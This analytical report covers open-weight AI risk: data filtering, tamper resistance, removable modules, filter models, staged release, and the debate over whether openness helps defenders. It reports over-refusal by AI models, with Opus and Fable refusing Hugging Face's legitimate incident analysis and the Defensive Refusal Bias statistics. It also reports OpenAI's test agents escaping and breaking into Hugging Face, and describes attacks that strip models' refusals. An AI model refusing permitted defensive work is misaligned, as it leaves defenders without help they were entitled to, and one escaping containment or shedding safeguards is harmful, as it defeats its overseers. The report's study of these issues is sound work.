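That attack is still small in absolute terms. It used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $136 at an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They think the real obstacle is good training material, since the dataset and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has established how good the material would have to be, so it is uncertain how strong that obstacle is.

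A filtered model can also use dangerous material that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. An agent that can search the web might find such papers itself. The model adds less in that case because the user could search too, but a novice may not know what to look for. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody has directly tested whether a large model ignorant of a field also searches it badly, as human novices do.

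A proprietary company can make use of this weakness by serving a filtered model to everyone and giving vetted scientists a database of the information that was filtered out. Once somebody has assembled such a database, an open-weight developer cannot keep it from users who would misuse it.

These were small models without chat training, and the tests were multiple-choice. Thinking Machines' open-weight model Inkling has 975 billion weights and trained on 45 trillion tokens (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*), about 140 times as many weights and 80 times as much text as the tested models. A larger model might learn a subject from the few documents that the filter misses, or work it out from harmless ones. However, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering had a stronger effect as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But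 OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, so success seems to depend on details that developers rarely publish.

The computation needed to filter training data is a poor reason not to do it. A classifier's computation depends on how much text it reads, while training computation depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of active weights. A classifier that used 0.83% of the training computation for a model with 6.9 billion active weights would therefore use only about 0.14% for Inkling, which has 41 billion. The larger drawbacks are paying experts to label examples and losing useful documents that the filter discards by mistake.

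### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Much of biology consists of particular findings, such as the conditions a procedure needs. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that a model learns these from specific documents and can't easily reason its way to them. If so, a developer can leave those documents out of the training data without making the model worse at most other things.

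Hacking relies on more general skills. A model that can find a programming error in order to fix it already has much of what it needs to exploit the error, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3. A filter that removed everything useful to a hacker would make the model bad at programming. The developer would then lose users, because programming is one of the main things people want from these models.

Hacking skill is also easier to rebuild. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack program works, so a model can practise by trial and error without any documents. The equivalent check in biology is a laboratory experiment. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing it, but the model still broke into simulated company networks in British tests.

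Filtering works badly against unwanted behaviour too. When earlier researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, requires no precise knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text. Filtering also can't stop a model from writing convincing emails for a fraudster, because that depends on the general ability to write well.

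### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also try to protect a model after pretraining. Ordinary safety training tends to make shallow changes to a model's behaviour and leave its underlying knowledge intact, so a little more training removes those changes. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make deeper changes that are harder to undo.

Several methods appeared in 2024. In one, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In another, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity (the numbers it calculates between reading a request and answering) changes for harmful requests but stays the same for harmless ones. The model can then no longer process harmful requests well.

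Developers of such methods often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attacked these defences, the best withstood only several hundred training steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper, who has worked on these defences, told an audience that it was hard to overstate how limited the progress had been.

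Part of the problem is that inventors test their safeguards against the attacks they had in mind, and an attacker can choose others. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a common test. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and varied the settings of each attack. It counted an attack as successful only if the model kept most of its ability, since a badly damaged model is of little use to an attacker. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, and the current defences largely failed.

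"Unlearning" methods aim to remove knowledge from a model, but a short course of further training often restores it. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and these lists differ from one another mainly along a few directions. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose that existing methods mostly make changes along those main directions, and that later training easily reverses these changes. They concentrated the changes in the minor directions instead, and the models became substantially more resistant to relearning on three datasets. Because earlier methods have often failed, other researchers still need to try to break this one. One member of Xiao's team works at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, so at least one large open-weight developer has staff working on the problem.

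O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about dangerous biology. This did little to suppress real knowledge, and the filtered models often scored higher on the test afterwards. The researchers suspect that the fake documents still focused the models on biology and helped them guess answers.

Even a successful tamper-resistance method would only make attacks more expensive. If removing a safeguard cost $10,000 instead of $100, most hobbyists would give up, but a criminal group might not. Tamper resistance could do more to prevent accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning, but current methods are weak here too. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, whereas the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out of their training data.

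### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Roland and colleagues, from the company AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, let the model learn the dangerous subject but try to control where in the weights the knowledge ends up. Their method adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. If h is the list of numbers entering a layer, the layer's output is

core(h) + m₁ × virology(h) + m₂ × cybersecurity(h) + …

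where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

During pretraining, every document has a subject label. The core and the virology module both process virology text. Training always adjusts the module on this text but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. On general text, training adjusts the core and occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. To remove virology knowledge before a release, the developer deletes the virology module.

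The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Removing a module hurt performance in its subject about as much as leaving that subject's documents out of training, and performance in the other subjects barely fell. A single training run can produce 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of modules, while filtering the training data would require a separate run for each version.

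The method also handles missing labels better than filtering does. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the model without its module predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. A filtered model did as well as an ordinary model after 85% of its training, because the unlabelled documents had slipped past the filter. The 60% figure is still high, but it overstates what the model knows about viruses, by an amount the experiment didn't measure, because much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is knowing English and how scientists write.

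The attack in this study was also mild. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens, about 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a stronger attacker to recover part of it. They measured only how well the models predicted text, and they don't know whether later training the models to converse and refuse requests would weaken the separation. They trained the cybersecurity module on academic papers, so the results don't show that a developer could remove the ability to break into a network while keeping the ability to program.

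Filtering is simpler for a developer that only wants to publish one model, but modules are more attractive to a company that also sells a service. Such a company could keep the virology module for vaccine researchers whose identity it has checked and publish the rest, while filtering would leave it with nothing to sell them unless it trained a second model. Caution would therefore cost companies like Meta and Amazon less with modules. Anthropic called modular training promising in July, but it has an interest in promoting its own research, and Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown the method only at small scale.

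*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a method that keeps public and private abilities in the same set of weights, which authorised users rearrange to reach the private ones. This avoids distributing an extra module, but it puts the private abilities in the file that everyone downloads, where a determined attacker can look for them at leisure. If those abilities were in a deleted module instead, the module would have to leak before an attacker could search it.

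### Separate filter models

A developer can also publish a second, smaller model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. Mistral's Shieldstral has 3 billion weights and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The host gives it some context, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the text or image to check. The program then turns the model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" into a score, with no written explanation, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). A mental-health service and a security firm can therefore use the same filter with different questions.

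To teach Shieldstral to apply rules it had never seen, Mistral made up sets of similar rules and had a language model rewrite harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a similar one. On unfamiliar rules, Shieldstral scored 91.3% on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% and a filter from Nvidia 91.8%, according to The Decoder. Both write out their reasoning before they answer, which takes longer.

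A filter that scores well on tests can still raise many false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a host handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. Customers will complain about the 999, and the host can reduce the complaints by raising the threshold for blocking a request.

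Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* states that the filter is available only for hosts to run themselves. It therefore protects only hosts who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues still recommend such filters because they prevent accidents and deter people with little skill.

### Testing and staged release

Before publishing a model, a developer can test how dangerous it would be without its refusals. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines did it for Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small by fine-tuning versions of both to comply with harmful requests and testing them on weapons and hacking. Four outside organisations also tested the models: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for conversations with vulnerable people, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. None of them found abilities that would add much to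 the risk from existing open-weight models.

The company held back Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports. It had published both models by the end of July. This is far more than most open-weight developers have done. But Inkling's documentation was thin. Willison found the model card much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory, and he found almost nothing of interest in the account of the training data. The company's conclusion also covers only Inkling's marginal risk.

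Staged release lets a developer gather evidence from real use as well as from tests. The developer can first let a small group use the model through an API, then open the API to everyone, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, and finally publish the weights. Until it publishes them, it can watch for abuse, fix faults and close accounts. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was a short version of this. Thinking Machines says the stages need not end in publication, but it hasn't yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next.

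Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones. A model in the green zone is acceptably safe even with its safeguards removed, so the developer can publish it. One in the yellow zone calls for staged or restricted access, and one in the red zone stays unpublished. The scheme is sensible, but developers decide which zone their own models belong in. Özcan and colleagues object to this kind of self-assessment in the case of gpt-oss, which OpenAI cleared by its own standards without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests. Anthropic wants testing to be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

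Some arrangements never make the full model public. A developer can publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody can run the model without them. Users then have to wait for data to travel to and from those servers for every word, and they might be able to reconstruct the missing layers from the answers. A developer could instead tie the model to special secure chips, or publish it in encrypted form. Methods for running a model while it is encrypted can so far handle only tens of millions of weights, less than a ten-thousandth of Inkling's size.

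### Licences, sharing sites and tracing

A licence can forbid dangerous uses, and a company with assets to lose may obey it, but it has no effect on criminals. Research cited by Tse and colleagues shows that the restrictions are also often lost when people modify a model and upload the result.

Sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese ModelScope have more practical power, because most people get their models there. They could check the identity of people who download the most capable models, or remove versions that somebody has stripped of refusals. But a site may receive thousands of new models a day, and someone has to run a model to find out what it will do. Hugging Face already struggles to find all the models that break its rules.

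Tracing could help with that. A developer can hide a watermark in the weights, a pattern that identifies copies of its model, but fine-tuning or compression often makes it undetectable. Even a perfect watermark would not have helped the dental clinic if the attacker had run the model at home. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to work out whether one descends from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little computation, but mapping a whole site would take millions of comparisons, and models merged from several others confuse the results.

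A third kind of tracing checks the developer's own claims. In principle, cryptography could let a company prove that it left certain documents out of its training data without revealing the data. For trillions of tokens, this still takes far too much computation. Until that changes, outsiders can check a claim of filtering only by testing how poorly the model answers questions on the filtered subject and how slowly it improves with further training.

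### Unsolved problems and what developers report

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* sorts its sixteen problems by the stage at which they arise.

| Stage | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, media and sizes of model; which abilities emerge from harmless text |
| Training methods | More durable unlearning; planting false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; stopping a model from using dangerous material that someone supplies |
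| Tampering tests | Rigorous common benchmarks; which changes to include when estimating the worst case; how to identify the attacks and defences that matter; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How easily attackers could reconstruct the private layers of a split model; how to make split models fast and cheap; whether secure chips or encryption are practical |
| Tracing | Watermarks that survive changes to a model; working out ancestry at scale; affordable proof of how a developer trained a model |

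For biology, the most serious gap is probably that a model can still use supplied material. Filtering can't prevent this, and the training methods that do prevent it don't survive tampering. For hacking, the main difficulty is the first one in the table, because nobody knows whether a developer can separate attack from defence.

The paper also covers what developers reported up to October 2025, based on documents for one popular model or model family from each of the ten organisations whose 2025 language models had the most downloads. Six developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, but two of these (Alibaba for Qwen3 and Google for Gemma 3) gave it three sentences or fewer, and some of the others meant data used after pretraining. Only OpenAI reported testing a tampered model. None of the developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing.

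Developers may do more than they document, and practice has improved since then, as Inkling and GLM-5.3 show. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* states that private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models. The filtering results support that explanation, because a method that uses less than 1% of the training budget and leaves other abilities intact should have spread quickly if developers gained from using it.

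### What one developer could do today

A developer about to train a model of Inkling's size could start by filtering dangerous biology out of its pretraining data, in every language the data includes. It would have to filter later training data as well. Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of Inkling's training, and such text could reintroduce the material that the first filter had removed.

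After pretraining, the developer would teach the model to refuse and could add circuit breaking. Filtering the training data leaves a model able to use dangerous material supplied in a prompt, and in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking made unaltered models worse at this. The developer would then attack its own model by removing the refusals and trying to teach it the missing biology, and pay outsiders to do the same. If the results were acceptable, it could offer the model through an API for some weeks and correct the problems users and testers found before publishing the weights. It could also include a filter model that is on by default, since hosts who don't much care would probably leave it on.

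These safeguards all use existing techniques, and most cost little compared with training the model. A novice who wanted help with a biological weapon would get much less from a model with them than from an unfiltered one. A business that used the model as supplied would have reasonable protection against accidents.

Hackers would lose little, because they could remove the refusals and use the programming skill that the developer had good reason to leave in. Fraud, propaganda and abusive role-play would also continue, since they need only fluent writing. Someone with biological expertise could give the model the missing documents, or gather enough of them to retrain it, though such a person needs the model's help less than a novice does.

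The developer also can't stop other companies from publishing equally capable models without filtering. If one does, anyone looking for dangerous biological information will download that model instead. The filter therefore protects the public only while the developer's model is clearly better than unfiltered ones, which may be a few months at the current pace of releases.

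## Whether wide access helps defenders and outside researchers

People can use downloaded weights to do harm, but also to defend against attacks and to study how models behave. Supporters of open weights argue that these uses make everyone safer, and that without open weights a few companies would hold too much power. Their best example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### How Hugging Face investigated the break-in

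Language models that sort Hugging Face's security alerts helped the company detect a break-in from a combination of signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's escaped test agents. To find out what the agents had done, staff wanted AI to read a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, list the passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

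The team first sent this material, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, to proprietary models through an API. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reported later that month that the models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log from leaving the company.

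The refusals slowed Hugging Face's response, though nobody has published by how much. Security researchers at Cisco Talos also say the switch delayed the response. The company could switch quickly because it had powerful computers and staff who work with open-weight models every day, which small businesses usually lack. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would be good enough for victims without expensive hardware.

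Using GLM-5.2 didn't resolve everything either. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a study of the incident, said on the website of the security training company SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its systems from clean copies because stray code from OpenAI's test looked just like real malware.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on proprietary services. Although working safeguards hindered Hugging Face, the cause of the attack supports that view, because missing safeguards helped OpenAI's agents.

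### What refusals cost other defenders

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refused 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, counting evasive and uselessly general answers as refusals.

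The models refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to "harden" a system, or close off ways to attack it. If an agent had to do both and the refusals were independent, it would avoid a refusal on both about 37% of the time (0.657 × 0.562). The models refused no requests for log analysis, the task that caused the trouble at Hugging Face, probably because the students' logs contained less attack code.

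Telling the models that the work was authorised made them more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave the statement out, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suspect that models have learned to associate these claims with jailbreaks. Since a criminal could make the same claim, a provider needs some other way to recognise defenders.

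The three models date from 2024, so their exact rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the complaints have continued. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng describes asking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check his team's own software for security flaws. Both refused to complete the review, and the team finished it with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. A security specialist told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.

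Political pressure may have made the refusals stricter. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), the US government's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported security experts' warnings that companies might respond by removing abilities that defenders rely on. A company can lose access to its market if it helps an attacker, but it usually loses only some goodwill and a few sales if it turns away a defender. Strong incentives for safety can therefore lead a company to refuse too many requests.

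### Whether verified access would have been enough

Anthropic already had a programme for security professionals when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as a free programme that reduced refusals from Opus and Sonnet for approved applicants but did not cover Fable. OpenAI had a similar programme but added Hugging Face to it only after the attack, according to OpenAI (2026).

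The Anthropic programme has since grown. Under the October 2026 rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its basic tier covers incident response and malware analysis, and individuals as well as organisations can apply. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they protect their accounts properly. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Higher tiers allow more offensive work, and the US government helps review applications for the highest tier.

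Even a two-day wait would have been a serious delay for Hugging Face, which needed only hours for the analysis once it had a model that would do it. If the company had joined the programme beforehand, Opus would probably have done much of the analysis, though Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet some refusals. The programme also normally requires Anthropic to keep customers' data. Hugging Face would have had to send its stolen passwords and keys to another company, or cancel them all first.

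Approved users can also lose access. Anthropic can withdraw it, and the government can interrupt the service for everyone, as the June restrictions showed. An open letter to the US commerce secretary and the national cyber director warned that cutting off the two models would weaken defenders, DIGIT reported. A downloaded model keeps working when access to hosted models is cut off. Lee concludes that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". In *When Frontier Models Say No*, Mari DeGrazia, who teaches a SANS course on running models locally, still advises investigators to use commercial models where those suit the job better.

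Another approach gives defenders a model's results without letting them direct the model. In August 2026 Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to scan business customers' code, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask for a working attack. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Giving defenders only the results works well for routine tasks with a predictable output, but it would have been a poor substitute for GLM-5.2, because an investigator who doesn't yet know what happened needs to ask unexpected questions.

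Prior approval would therefore have solved most of the refusal problem, but not the problems of confidentiality and dependence. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best proprietary models at hacking, but it was still good enough to read the logs. Hugging Face's experience supports keeping one such open-weight model in reserve much more than it supports publishing every stronger one.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

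Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that many outside researchers will find and fix more flaws than a few companies can, and that relying on a handful of proprietary models creates single points of failure. They ask politicians to avoid "premature restrictions".

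Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days that his company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. Both sides also want targeted rules against illegitimate distillation. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) therefore describes both companies as opposing such bans.

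Amodei and the signatories disagree about what should happen before a model is released. Amodei wants mandatory tests for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for a model's tendency to act against its operators' wishes. The tests would apply to every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would exempt weaker ones from start-ups and universities. He thinks they would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. The signatories also favour testing, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for a service that its owner can correct or withdraw, but it suits published weights badly because nobody can recall them after the harm appears.

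Amodei also doubts that publishing weights necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and that the question should be settled by testing.

Each side's position fits its business. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* explains that open-weight models help Nvidia sell chips and put pressure on the prices Anthropic can charge. Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Amodei's reply also repeats his call to keep advanced chips out of China, which would cost Nvidia sales and slow some of Anthropic's competitors. These interests don't determine whether either side's arguments are right. They also don't fully predict who signed the letter, since OpenAI and Google sell mostly proprietary models and both signed, though a few days late.

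Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that the letter's supporters took the hack as proof that defenders need open models. Safety advocates saw it as a preview of what anyone might do once open-weight models caught up with the ones that had escaped.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have some advantages over hackers. Saxe (2026), a security researcher, points out in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. He thinks skilled attackers have less to gain from AI because they can already get into almost any organisation. He adds that AI has been good at writing deceptive messages for several years without transforming crime.

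The first part of this argument supports wide access to proprietary services at least as well as it supports open weights. Saxe wants companies to offer strong hacking models widely while watching for abuse, because attackers avoid services that monitor them. That would give defenders "an unfair advantage". Published weights can't give them that advantage. He also supports publishing more American weights, but partly because he thinks it's risky for American companies to abandon the open-weight market.

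Defenders can also end up worse off when AI speeds up both attacks and fixes. Suppose an attacker and a software company discover the same flaw on the same day. Without AI, the attacker needs 30 days to build a working attack. The company needs 10 days to write a fix, and its customers take another 30 to install it, so the attacker has 40 − 30 = 10 days to use the attack. With AI, the attack and the fix each take one day, but customers still need 30 days to install the fix, so the attacker has 31 − 1 = 30 days. If customers' computers installed the fix in one day, the attacker would have 2 − 1 = 1 day.

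In this invented example, wide access to AI helps attackers until customers install updates faster. Large technology companies can often update quickly, while hospitals and small firms may take months. Giving defenders a strong model early would let them fix many flaws before attackers could find them, as the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview did, but only defenders with access would benefit. Publishing the weights gives everyone access, including the volunteers and small companies that restricted releases miss, but ends defenders' head start.

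In October 2026, which some people began calling "Black October", researchers disclosed many serious software flaws, including some in the programming language PHP. Lambert, who had defended open models, asked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) whether he had underestimated the danger. He described a huge effort to repair the internet's software, thought the strain on security staff looked like "the system working", and expected the surge in newly found flaws to last a long time. Disclosed flaws are an ambiguous sign, because attackers can exploit them and defenders can now fix them. The Next Web reported that researchers had found the PHP flaws with OpenAI's and Google's models, so that work didn't require open weights.

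Defenders have fewer advantages in biology. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas protection would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. A better model might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions. The letter's case for defenders is about hacking and doesn't cover this difference.

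There are other defences besides vaccines, however. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points to companies that make DNA to order, which can refuse suspicious customers. An attacker also has to succeed in a laboratory, and nobody has shown how much current models help with that. This uncertainty is a stronger reason for caution in biology than in hacking, since one mistake could do far more harm and developers can filter out much of the dangerous knowledge at little expense.

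### Research that needs weights

Outsiders can study a proprietary model only through its answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out which scientific conclusions this access allows. The table gives the paper's main results, with examples from AI safety.

| Aim | Example | Proprietary service | Published weights |
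|---|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | One successful jailbreak | Enough | Enough |
| Measure behaviour | How often a model refuses | Enough only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Which model has better refusal training | Also requires separating the model from its filters | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from outside | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | Also requires information that companies withhold | Enough |
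| Explain behaviour from the inside | Which internal activity produces a refusal | Impossible | Sometimes enough |

Companies don't always announce changes to their services. On one test of recognising prime numbers, the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 experiment now, because OpenAI has withdrawn both the March and June versions of that model.

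A proprietary service also combines the model with filters, hidden instructions and sometimes web search, so SaferAI could not tell from its test whether Claude Opus 4.7 or a filter had refused. With the weights, a researcher can run the model without these additions. The researcher can also see the probability the model gives each possible next word, which is usually a better measure of its confidence than its answer when asked how sure it is.

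Researchers always need a model's weights to study its internal activity, and the *TamperBench* attacks on safeguards required them too. To learn whether a behaviour came from particular training documents, researchers may also need the training data or code, which the leading open-weight developers rarely publish. O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models to test data filtering.

These needs don't by themselves justify publishing the largest models. In 2025, outside safety researchers seemed to make little use of the full DeepSeek-R1 and to prefer models with 8 to 70 billion weights, which are much cheaper to run. No count backs this impression, but it fits the main experiments on data filtering and removable modules, which also used small models. A developer could therefore publish a small model and keep the large one private without preventing most of this research. It could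 also filter biology out of the small model with less fear of losing customers, who mostly want the large one.

Some dangers may appear only in large models, such as the ability to carry out a long attack or to notice a safety test. Better tools will make large models easier to study. Companies could let outside researchers examine these models on company computers, but they would then choose their own examiners and might turn away critics. Publishing weights removes that conflict of interest. Researchers can study many questions using a large model that is already public, so each further release helps research less than the first one did.

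The letter compares this kind of research with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair, but the comparison is only partly right. Nobody can find a danger just by reading a model's billions of weights, the way a programmer can find a mistake by reading source code. Correcting a fault in a model also usually takes more training.

### Concentration of power

Elizabeth Seger led the 2023 paper on the dangers of publishing highly capable models. She says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

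*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) gave an early and detailed argument that restricting access to AI models would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, was answering a proposal to regulate the development of the most powerful models. He argued that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no one can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator that required such a guarantee would therefore have to keep the public away from the full model and let them use only a restricted service. The few people with full access would then have far more power than everyone else. They could use the model to build better ones, so their lead would grow, and anyone who wanted power would try to join them or steal the weights.

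Howard wanted governments to regulate dangerous uses instead, to protect places such as chemical laboratories, and to trust that most people would use AI to create and protect. He compared this to the Enlightenment idea that ordinary people could be trusted with education and the vote.

Some of what Howard described has happened. Companies now keep their strongest models for internal use or for selected partners, and give the public more restricted versions. But Howard also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful because only its use does harm. Yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. If a test counts as use, then rules about use have to apply inside the laboratory, which Howard wanted to avoid.

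AI Frontiers warned in 2025 of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent essential technology from a few companies. It recommended allowing powerful open models by default, partly because even the best models then gave criminals only "negligible advantages", which is no longer true of hacking. The concern about dependence holds up better, and open weights help address it. A business that can switch to Kimi or Qwen is harder to overcharge, and a newspaper or opposition party can use a model that no company or government can switch off.

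Open weights do much less to spread the ability to build models, which still takes vast computing resources. AI Frontiers accepts that only a few rich companies may be able to develop the best models, and that they may not keep releasing them. The current supply of open-weight models depends largely on a handful of Chinese companies, and their government could tell them to stop.

Amodei is also worried about concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of authoritarian governments. He says the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret for its army and police. Publishing weaker models would not take that power away, though it could leave other people better equipped to resist it. How well published models protect people against a company that abuses its position depends on how far they trail the best model. A model three months behind can replace most of what a customer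 buys, but if better AI speeds up AI development, as Howard expected, three months could become a very large lead.
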